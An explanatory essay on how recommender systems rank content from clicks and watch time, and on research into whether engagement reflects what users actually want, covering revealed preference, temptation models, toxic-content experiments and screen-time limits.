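# How recommender systems can learn what users want, beyond what they click

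## How recommender systems learn from behaviour

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items (posts, videos, films, products) for a particular user. These systems choose much of what people see on YouTube, Netflix, Spotify, Amazon and X. The field dates from the early 1990s. In 1992 researchers at Xerox PARC built Tapestry, an email filter that drew on other readers' opinions. In 1994 GroupLens began to recommend news items that like-minded users, called "neighbours", had rated highly.

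Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, define the task formally. Given a set of users and a set of items, a function f assigns a number to each user-item pair, and the system shows each user the items with the highest numbers. Most of the research goes into learning f. The definition does not specify what the number measures, which could be the item's benefit to the user, the provider's profit, or a mixture. On the big platforms it is mostly a prediction of what the user will do, and whether that also predicts what the user wants depends on what "wants" means.

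### Ratings and behaviour

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the platform logs, such as a click, a purchase or forty seconds of viewing, whether or not the user meant it as feedback. Early research used ratings, arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells were empty, and the algorithm predicted the missing ratings.

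Platforms moved to behaviour because it provides far more data than ratings do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a typical user of one of China's largest short-video apps is shown about 400 videos a day and watches some 120 of them for five seconds or more. Nobody would rate that many videos, but the app can learn from each one without a rating, because the video fills the screen and the user has to either watch it or swipe it away. This takes no extra effort from users, and it provides data on people who never rate anything. Platforms do use surveys and control buttons to some extent, but *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) notes that these signals are too sparse to have much influence.

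Behaviour is also noisier. Castells and Jannach point out that a typical implicit dataset holds only ones and blanks. A one means that the user viewed or bought the item, but not necessarily that they liked it. A blank may mean that they disliked it, or only that they never came across it. Likes fall between implicit and explicit feedback. They are deliberate judgements, and some engineers class them as explicit, but the platform logs them with clicks and trains the same models on both. The industry groups clicking, watching, liking, replying and sharing under the term "engagement".

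### Retrieval: from millions of videos to a shortlist

In an invented example, a four-minute video shows a famous chef ridiculing a beginner's attempt at ramen. Someone uploads it in the afternoon to an app with millions of videos. At half past one that night, a man who cooks a lot opens the app.

Running the best available model on every video in the catalogue would take far too long, so the system works in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the classic two-stage design, in which one model generates candidates, a step now usually called retrieval, and a second ranks them. The Chinese app narrows billions of videos to several million, scores those, and sends 10 to 20 to the phone at a time. X scores far fewer. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the company's published code, each request starts with a few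 thousand candidate posts, of which 50 survive the scoring and 35 appear.

Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users or items. A two-tower model produces both kinds, using two neural networks. The user tower turns the cook's viewing history and profile into a list, and the item tower turns what the platform knows about a video, such as its title and description, into a list of the same length. The system measures how well the two match by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the lists position by position and adding up the results.

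Suppose the lists had only three numbers. If the cook's list is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and the ramen clip's is (0.8, 0.0, 0.5), their match is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92. A football clip with the list (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the system doesn't recommend it. Training finds these numbers. Engineers don't assign a meaning such as "cooking" to any position, and people can rarely interpret the numbers.

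Recommender systems train on logs of user behaviour. *LongRetriever* (2025) describes a common method, in which the model processes the logged data in small batches and adjusts its parameters so that the items a user interacted with score higher than the other items in the batch. People with similar histories tend to get similar recommendations. A clip that is a few hours old has almost no interaction history, but the item tower can use its title and description to place it near similar items.

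The method is fast because neither tower needs the other's input, so the platform can compute and index the item lists in advance. When the cook opens the app, the platform computes only his list, then uses an approximate nearest-neighbour search to find the closest items without checking every one. But a dot product "oversimplifies user-item interactions", according to *SilverTorch* (2025), which uses it to pick out roughly 10,000 to 100,000 items and then runs a richer neural network over those before retrieval ends.

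Some platforms now use large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to retrieve items to recommend. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) gives each YouTube video a short sequence of code words and trains a version of Google's Gemini to write the codes of videos a user is likely to watch next. YouTube uses the system in production. The model is still trained to predict videos that the user clicked, and a handcrafted reward determines how much each click counts.

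### Ranking: a weighted sum of predictions

The ramen clip is now on the shortlist, where a heavier model predicts what the cook would do with each candidate. Carroll and colleagues give the general form of the ranking score:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each fₖ is a prediction about one signal, typically the probability that the user will like the item, or reply to it, or share it. Each wₖ is the weight the platform puts on that signal. A few signals don't depend on the user, such as the chance that an item breaks the content rules.

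Suppose, for illustration, that a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 5, and that the ramen clip is competing for the top slot with a video of a man folding dumplings. The model gives the dumpling video a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, for a score of 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.25. It gives the ramen clip a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, for a score of 0.05 × 1 + 0.06 × 5 = 0.35. The ramen clip gets the top slot, even though a viewer is four times as likely to like the dumpling video.

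Real weights can be steeper. X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions in the documentation of its feed, from liking a post to reporting it, and in August 2026 the company published the weights as well. Social Media Today, drawing on Business Insider's reading of the code, gives these:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | about 5 |
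| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43 |
| Mute the author | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

With these numbers, the dumplings score 0.15 and the ramen clip scores 0.325, so the gap widens. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the cook reports the ramen clip would lower its score by 0.234 to 0.091, putting the dumplings ahead.

As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. It doesn't count the likes or reports the post has already collected, so the claim that spread when the weights came out, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is wrong. Rare actions need large weights because their tiny probabilities would otherwise add almost nothing to the sum. Commenters under Slashdot's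 *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* raised the more basic doubt that no outsider can check whether X runs the code it publishes.

The choice of signals matters as much as the weights. The code that X released when it was still called Twitter apparently did not predict dwelling, which means pausing on a post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* approved of the omission, arguing that such predictions favour trashy content that people can't help staring at. X's current code does reward dwelling, but at only 0.004 per predicted second, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

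Replies have caused more visible trouble. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that they make up under 7% of interactions on X, based on a study of 715 users. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by calling the reply predictor the largest contributor to rage bait in people's feeds, because angry replies had been bringing users more of what angered them. X responded by raising the reply weight for friends' posts. Bier called this a "15x boost", but the blogger reads the code as adding 15 to the usual weight of 5, quadrupling it, and only for original posts by people who follow each other.

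After computing the sum, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also lowers the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and 43.75% for the third, with a floor of 25%. Other platforms add a step that evaluates whole lists. At Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users, one model assembles about 70 possible lists from 60 videos and another selects the best one.

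### A/B tests: how platforms choose between versions

Platforms typically use A/B tests to choose how much weight to give each behaviour, such as whether a reply should count as much as ten likes, and to judge new models. Engineers randomly assign users to the current system (A, the control) or the new version (B, the treatment), without telling them which one they have. After a trial that usually lasts weeks, the engineers compare the groups on clicks, viewing time, sales or retention (whether people come back), and keep the better version.

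Before testing a recommender on live users, engineers run cheaper tests on old logs. They hide part of the log and check whether the model predicts it. Castells and Jannach report that the results often correlate weakly, or not at all, with results from live users. *NEXT* (2026), which describes a video recommender tested on a platform of about 100 million users, gives one reason: a model scores well on these tests for reproducing past engagement and loses points for a sensible suggestion that the user never had the chance to see.

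The gains in live tests are small in percentage terms. *SWIM* (2026) reports that in a week-long test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic, a new list-picking model raised time spent in the app by 0.351% and seven-day retention by 0.048%. Kuaishou's users average over two hours a day in the app, so the added time is about 25 seconds a day per person. Across 400 million people that adds up to a lot of viewing, and engineers ship changes for gains of this size.

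Engagement measures don't always move together. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which a new model cut quick skips by 6.23% and raised videos per session from 28.52 to 31.16, while total viewing time and likes barely changed. YouTube's language-model retrieval had 1.42 times the click-through rate of the older system on long videos but only 0.72 times the viewing time per view, which a platform could judge as better or worse depending on whether it counts clicks or minutes. *NEXT* classes a 0.53% rise in watch time as user satisfaction, which is accurate only if people watch what they want to watch (the assumption of revealed preference).

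A test can also change the system it measures, because the system keeps learning from the users being tested. Luo and colleagues studied a spring 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a Chinese app added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, and removed the bonus for each user once they had been shown a reminder. Late-night use in the treated group rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

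The researchers' explanation is that the reminders revealed a taste for celebrity videos, which the recommender had been showing too rarely. The recommender learned from this new evidence and continued to show more of them. By the measure that platforms use, the match between users and videos had improved. The researchers tracked usage and viewing, so the study doesn't show whether the people who were up late watching were glad of the change.

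### One late-night video, six measures

Different meanings of "what the user wants" often agree. For example, a man looks for a film, enjoys it, and would choose it again. The ramen clip is a harder case.

Suppose a four-minute clip of a chef making broth reaches the top of a cook's feed. The cook watches it all, starts it again and types an angry reply. This logged behaviour is his engagement, and it is very strong. The clip's utility is the good it does him by his own judgement, which is slight, because he gets one trick with the broth and a bad mood. His stated preference is what he expresses when asked or of his own accord. It favours the clip, since he told the app last week that he would like more cooking videos. His intent is what he is trying to do in this session, and the clip doesn't suit it, because he was looking for something dull to fall asleep to. His values are the general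 principles he holds important across situations. They include kindness to beginners, which the chef doesn't show. His considered preference is what he would choose with adequate information, good options and self-control, which in this case is a patient lesson on the same broth on Saturday afternoon.

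## Revealed preference, or the step from clicks to wants

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they do. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what shoppers buy, without any claim about what goes on in their heads. Earlier economists had derived choices from preferences, but revealed preference theory starts from choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes a preference ordering in this theory as "a formal representation of choice behaviour".

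In the simplest version, a person reveals that X is at least as good as Y by picking X from a set of options that also contains Y. This works only if the person's choices are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. C(A) is the set of options a person picks from the set A. If X is in C(A) and Y is in A, then for every set B where X is in B and Y is in C(B), X must also be in C(B). A shopper who takes only pears from a bowl of pears and plums on Monday, and only plums from the same bowl on Tuesday, violates the axiom.

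Recommender engineers rarely mention Samuelson, but they rely on revealed preference when they train models to treat a click as a sign of interest and keep whichever version of the system gets more engagement. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) call this approach behaviourism in *Behaviorism Is Not Enough*, and they use the term to include ignoring what users say when it disagrees with what they do.

The borrowed version makes a stronger claim than many economists would. On the strict reading, a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, so "the cook prefers the ramen clip" means that he watches it when he could watch something else. It doesn't follow that the clip is good for him, or that he is glad he watched it. Getting from the pattern to that conclusion takes several more assumptions:

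1. A user has one consistent set of preferences.
2. The user picks the best available option by those preferences.
3. The options on the screen are a fair test of what the user wants.
4. The action that the platform logs means that the user approves of the item.
5. So more engagement means a better-served user.

The general case for trusting behaviour is that it takes time or effort. Watching a film takes two hours, while telling a survey that you love documentaries takes no effort and may be flattering. Behavioural data is also plentiful and useful for making recommendations. Ekstrand and Willemsen, who criticise behaviourism, cite the engineer Xavier Amatriain's judgement, from experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". But engineers usually measure that success by how users respond to the recommendations, so it mainly shows that past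 behaviour predicts later behaviour.

### One consistent set of preferences

People's tastes may be stable enough for a recommender to learn, even though their moods change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) assume this in their simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They reason that an item's utility to a user probably varies little over time, and varies least when the choice is important.

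The economist Amartya Sen concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest, Erna, whose host offers her the last apple in the fruit basket. She declines, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. These choices seem to conflict, because the orange should make no difference to whether she prefers an apple to nothing. They make sense once we know that she doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit. A viewing log records what people chose, but not the aims or norms behind their choices.

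Sen (1977) made an earlier complaint, in *Rational Fools*, that applies more directly to recommenders. Economists gave each person a single preference ordering and expected it to describe the person's choices, interests and welfare, as well as their idea of what should be done. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". A person can freely choose to spend an evening helping a neighbour move house, even if they would enjoy doing something else more. A ranking score likewise gives each item one number, and the conclusion in line 5 uses a number built from predicted behaviour as a measure of benefit. People can also want incompatible things at different moments, which is a problem for premise 1 even if an observer knows all their aims.

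### Picking the best option

Premise 2 is most plausible when somebody compares a few options and pays for one, as when buying a washing machine. Much of what happens in a feed is different. On a full-screen video app, the next clip starts by itself, so a viewer can watch it without doing anything.

Attention also depends on an item's position in the list. Chaney and colleagues model this by multiplying the item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n is its position, which roughly matches how clicks fall off down a page. The first item keeps its full appeal and the tenth keeps about 16%, so a user would have to find the tenth more than six times as appealing as the first to pick it. When the user clicks the first item, the log records a choice of it over the tenth, which the user may hardly have looked at.

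Users also choose before they know what they are getting. In the same model, a user can foresee only part of an item's utility before consuming it, and can base the choice only on that part. Some philosophers who regard preferences as states of mind make the related point that a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. The cook may tap on a video called "The only broth recipe you need" because he believes it contains a recipe. If it doesn't, his tap was still sensible, but it is evidence that he likes recipes rather than videos like that one.

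In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed two groups, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, about how often they experience "hesitation", when they are unsure whether an item is interesting, and "tolerance", when they carry on with it after realising that it isn't. Nearly all respondents had experienced hesitation, and many said tolerance wasted their time and frustrated them. A platform that counts clicks can mistake both for interest.

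### Who chose the options

A user with consistent preferences who always picks the best option on the screen can reveal a preference only among the options shown. Defenders of premise 3 would reply that the selection is wide, because a feed never runs out, most apps have a search box, and the recommender is designed to find things the user will like. They would add that, with enough data, it should eventually learn what each person wants.

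Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, built a model to test whether it would. Their users satisfy the first two premises by design. On each visit the platform shows two items, and the user takes whichever has the higher utility, or takes neither and does something else. Items are either popular or niche. In the paper's main numerical example, popular items have an average utility of 1 for everybody. Niche items have an average utility of (1 − p)/p for a small fraction p of users, the fans, and −1 for everyone else. Averaged over all users, a niche item's utility is zero, the same as the average for doing something else. Utilities vary randomly from visit to visit, so people don't always take the same type.

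Suppose that 5 users in 100 are fans, so a niche item is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 to each of them. If the platform shows everyone two popular items, each user takes one with probability 2e/(1 + 2e), so about 84 of the 100 engage. If it swaps one popular item for a niche one, all 5 fans engage but only about 72 of the other 95 do, for a total of 77. A platform that maximises engagement on that visit therefore shows two popular items. Yet by the paper's formulas, the total utility of the 100 users is about 186 with two popular items and 229 with one of each.

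Measures of engagement and utility give different results because a click counts once, however much the user enjoys the item. Showing a fan a niche item raises the chance of engagement from 84% to nearly 100%, while the fan's utility rises from about 2 to 19.

More data doesn't solve the problem. A platform that shows only popular items can't learn who the fans of other items are, because those users never get the chance to pick them. Besbes and colleagues prove that when these fans are rare enough, showing only popular items maximises engagement over the long run as well as on a single visit.

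Their alternative starts by showing each user one item of each type. After every visit, it updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan, and if that falls below its starting level, it switches permanently to popular items. When fans are rare, about nine in ten of the other users see the niche type only once. For a platform that counts only the present visit, this lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. If the platform gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, engagement falls by only 0.12%, because exploration ends early, and utility rises by 53.4%.

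The size of that gain depends on the strong assumption that the rarer a niche item's fans are, the more each of them loves it. This follows from keeping the average utility of niche items at zero. With fans at 1% of users, a fan gets 99 times as much utility from a niche item as from a popular one, which seems high for a video. The conflict between engagement and utility also appeared in simulations where tastes were distributed differently and the platform didn't know the distribution in advance, as long as keen fans were rare enough. The model leaves out boredom, changing tastes and inconsistent preferences.

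Real recommenders do explore, but they also learn from choices that earlier versions of themselves shaped. Chaney and colleagues simulated this feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew every user's true utilities. Training on data from the loop made users behave more alike without a matching gain in utility, and repeated retraining strengthened the effect. The users with the lowest relative utility had become the most like others. A researcher who saw only the log might conclude that these users shared the majority's tastes.

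Offline tests can miss this problem because a model scores well on them by reproducing the log. The problem also seems to occur outside simulations. For example, the Chinese app had shown celebrity videos too rarely before its bedtime campaign.

### Clicks without approval

Platforms have a reasonable but incomplete defence of premise 4. They already count blocks and reports as negative, and a few misread actions should matter little among thousands, but averaging removes only random errors. If a certain kind of post regularly draws angry replies, a system that rewards replies will keep overrating it, as happened with rage bait on X. Ekstrand and Willemsen mention feeds full of "hate-reads", which people open because they expect to be annoyed.

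Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* and found that users change how they interact with a recommender to steer it. A click made for that purpose is closer to a stated preference, though the platform logs it like any other click.

An experiment that hid toxic posts provides the most direct evidence on whether engagement means approval. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid posts and comments from a random group of these users if a classifier predicted that more than three in ten readers would call them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. It hid 7% of what the group would have seen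 and cut the average toxicity of their feeds by 73%.

People in the treated group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, about 9% of the average, and ad impressions there fell by 27%. They opened the comments under posts 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter. Likes, posts and reposts hardly changed, with weak evidence of a fall on Facebook, no clear effect on Twitter and weak evidence of a small rise on YouTube. One explanation is that a like is a public endorsement, while opening the comments is private. If so, likes are better evidence of approval than clicks.

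The extension's users chose to spend less time on the platforms. Under revealed preference, this means the extension made them worse off, but the researchers point out that the opposite could be true. Someone may dislike toxic posts and still be unable to resist reading the comments, so more toxicity raises their engagement and lowers their welfare.

They looked for this pattern in a second experiment, with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although this earned them nothing. To measure welfare, they asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a future task. There was some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that reading it made them worse off. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount people wanted, and they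 found the post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version. So the same rise in clicks went with different effects on welfare, depending on the post.

A later experiment makes it harder to describe toxic posts as engaging but harmful. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit and again hid toxic content for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect.

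The treated users also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers suggest that in removing hostility, the filter also removed news of what people's friends were arguing about. Here revealed preference may have been more accurate than the common-sense view that people are better off without toxic posts. But anxiety symptoms are only one measure of welfare, and they don't show which feed the users would have chosen.

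Economic models give reasons to doubt that line 5 can be defended by pointing out that people who dislike a feed are free to leave. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski's *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content if that content keeps people there longer. Harmful content reduces what people will pay for a subscription, so a subscription platform lacks this incentive unless network effects keep its users from leaving. *Addictive Platform Design*, by Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), models a dominant platform with a smaller rival, where some users ignore the harm that content does them. In this model, competition never produces the best outcome for users, and when people move away from the dominant platform, both platforms may show more harmful content.

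### When behaviour is good evidence

Ekstrand and Willemsen give two explanations for why a user might say one thing and do another. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case the platform should go by behaviour. Or the user may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on it will make change harder. Their example comes from a keynote by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key measure is whether people watch, which can't distinguish someone who gets value from the service from someone who is addicted to it.

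Behaviour is better evidence of what a person wants when they knew what was on offer, had a real alternative and gave something up to get the item. If the cook searches for a broth recipe on Saturday, compares three videos and buys the bones, it is fairly safe to conclude that he wanted to make broth. If a clip starts by itself at half past one in the morning and he doesn't swipe it away, the platform can better predict what he will do the next night, but it has learned much less about what he wants.

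Even without asking him, a platform can distinguish some of these cases by looking at what happens after the click. Zou and colleagues ran live tests on a video platform with millions of users, in which the system stopped counting signs of tolerance, such as shallow viewing, as full interest. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. This suggests that the system had been counting some unwanted viewing as interest. But coming back is also behaviour, and people sometimes return out of habit or because they have nowhere better to go.

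## Inconsistent preferences and temptation

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party to explain how a platform can fail people it is trying to please. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, so the host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl. The guest finishes those too, and goes home wishing somebody had moved the bowl. The host means well, but takes eating the crisps as proof of wanting them. The same inference would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

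A guest eating crisps can want another one now and also want to have eaten fewer, so he doesn't have one consistent set of preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues model this conflict with two decision-makers inside each user: an impulsive self (system 1), which reacts to the item in front of it, and a reflective self (system 2), which looks ahead. The model assumes the platform aims only to improve the user's welfare but can observe only how long people stay. Any harm the platform does therefore comes from misreading users rather than from a profit motive.

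### A session with two decision-makers

In the basic model, a user watches a stream of items one at a time. Four quantities determine how the session goes:

- p is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the user carries on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
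- v is the average worth of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it wants more.
- W is the worth of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.

In the first of the session's two phases, the reflective self wants to keep watching, so it makes no difference which self is in control. The user watches one item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q). Each item is worth v and takes time worth W, so the phase's expected net value is (v−W)/(1−q).

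In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. There is one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, for an expected p + p² + … = p/(1−p) items. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost W each. Adding the phases together gives:

expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

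expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is below zero, the user doesn't open it and the session length is zero.

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 2, so that a wanted item is worth twice as much as the alternative. The formulas then give:

| p | q | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
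| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, nothing tempts the impulsive self, and the user watches five items and leaves satisfied. As p rises, the user still watches five wanted items, but then watches more and more unwanted ones. At p = 5/6, the user watches five of each, and the wasted time exactly cancels the benefit. At any higher p, the user quits.

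The last two rows have the same session length, but one user gains 10 and the other gains nothing. An engineer who A/B tested either feed against the one in the first row would see session length double, so both feeds would look equally successful.

A platform that raises p to lengthen sessions will also get misleading feedback, because sessions keep getting longer until the visit is worth nothing to the user, and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p can change, the value that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero utility. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey" and note that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

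### When longer sessions are a good sign

Platforms can change the hidden quantities p, q and v only indirectly, by changing things engineers can see, such as the topics or lengths of videos. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations that a platform can reach its "content manifold". The shape of that set determines whether engagement is a good guide.

Longer sessions mean happier users if p stays at zero while q and v rise together, as they might when a platform finds better science videos, but unhappier users if only p can rise. Often the quantities are linked, because what grips people is also partly what they enjoy. Suppose q is 0.8 and an item's worth rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. Raising p from 0 to about 0.55 then raises utility from 5 to 6.5, because the gain from better items exceeds the loss from extra unwanted ones. Beyond that, utility falls, reaching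 zero at p ≈ 0.9. Over the full range from p = 0 to p ≈ 0.9, sessions keep getting longer, from 5 items to 14.5. So a platform that banned everything moreish would also make this user worse off than the best available feed.

Engagement can mislead even without temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than another available feed, it must either be more moreish than that other feed or have a higher q and a lower v. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos that one short video could have replaced. The user wants to watch every video in the series because the job isn't finished, but would have been better off with the short one. With p at zero, moving from q = 0.8 and v = 2 to q = 0.9 and v = 1.3 doubles the session from 5 items to 10 but cuts utility from 5 to 3.

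Conversely, engagement is a safe target if no content is very moreish and all of it is similar in value. Suppose that every feed has p of at most 0.05 and an average value within 0.05 of 2, and that the user views five items on the feed that is best for them. By the paper's formula, maximising session length would reduce the user's utility by at most about 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to design features. Autoplay raises p because it gives the reflective self fewer chances to step in. A reminder to take a break works like an item that has no pull, has no value and doesn't change whether the user wants more. If one item in ten is a reminder, utility on the feed in the table with p = 0.8 rises from 1 to about 1.9, and sessions shorten from 9 items to about 8. On the feed with p = 0 and q = 0.8, the same reminders lower utility from 5 to about 4.4.

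Offering a choice of videos also has mixed effects. It helps the reflective self find something good, but each thumbnail may tempt the impulsive self. If each has a 20% chance of tempting it, there is a 67% chance that at least one on a screen of five will. Platforms that choose the number of options by engagement will therefore tend to show too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where they show too few.

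### What the model leaves out

The model treats items as independent draws from a fixed pool, whereas on a real platform one celebrity video tends to lead to more. It leaves out habit formation, so in the model a long session tonight doesn't make one tomorrow more likely. It also counts the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is disputable. Users in the model switch abruptly from wanting more to having had enough, but this matters less because a version in which interest fades gradually gives similar behaviour.

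The strongest assumption is that users foresee their own lapses. To quit at the right point, they needn't know p or q, but they must correctly judge how good a visit will be on average. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies how much foresight users need to steer an algorithm towards their own interests. In that model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and the impulsive self determines for how long.

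Temptation can also affect which item people pick. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two numbers for each user: its enrichment, which is the good it does, and its temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest value of

λ × enrichment + (1−λ) × temptation

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much enrichment counts at the moment of choice. The options always include something off the platform.

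One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. The film would have been just as enriching at home, but there were more alternatives there.

Under this formula, recommending the most enriching item can backfire. Suppose a user with λ = 0.4 could instead scroll through another app, which has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8 and so scores 5.2. A documentary with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1 scores only 4.6, so the user leaves to scroll. A cookery series with 6 for each scores 6, so the user watches it. Recommending the series therefore does this user more good. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull, or nothing.

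### Films people mean to watch

DVD rental by post separated choosing a film from watching it, so a customer's plans and later impulses could be recorded separately. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied Quickflix, an Australian company whose customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted. On its most popular plan, customers paid a flat monthly fee to have three discs at home at a time, with no limit on how long they kept them. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

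The researchers placed films on a scale from "want", meaning mostly short-term pleasure, to "should", meaning mostly long-term benefit. They had 145 American volunteers rate films on both qualities. They then used the ratings of 500 films that Quickflix also stocked to predict scores for its whole catalogue, based on each film's genre, age and other features. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, scored as the most extreme "should" film.

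Customers kept films that were good for them longer, as expected if they were putting off watching them. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about 17%, or a day and a half, longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers also sometimes changed their minds about which film to watch first. Milkman and colleagues looked at 11,964 pairs of films in which the customer had ranked one above the other and was sent the second before the first came back. Customers returned the second film first 13.3% of the time when the first was more of a "should" than the second, compared with 11.3% when it was less of one.

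Customers might have kept "should" films longer for reasons other than temptation. Liking them more doesn't seem to explain it, because "should" films were less popular overall and allowing for popularity didn't change the result. Customers may also have sensibly kept a serious film at hand for the right mood. Milkman and colleagues argue against this because customers held "should" films for less extra time as they gained experience, which suggests they were correcting a mistake. In a separate survey of 121 people who recalled returning films in the wrong order, 64.5% said the "want" film had simply been more appealing when the time came, while 31.4% said they had been saving the other for the right mood.

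The effect is small. When the researchers analysed customers one by one, 55% tended to hold "should" films longer and 45% did the opposite. The measure is also rough, because the researchers used strangers' ratings to classify which films were good for people. Still, the study shows that the same person can rank the same films differently in advance than on the night they watch. A streaming service that logs only what people watch would miss the earlier ranking.

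### Paying to be stopped

The DVD study is about which item people choose, while the crisps model is about how long they keep consuming. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measures the second problem on phones, defining a self-control problem as consuming more now than you would have chosen in advance.

In spring 2020, about 2,000 American adults joined the experiment through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't mention phone use. They installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. The final sample was 1,933 people.

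A random 60% of participants could use the app to set daily time limits for each of their other apps. Changes took effect the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached. Limits were optional, but 89% set ones tight enough to restrict their use, and 78% still had them more than three weeks after the last survey. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

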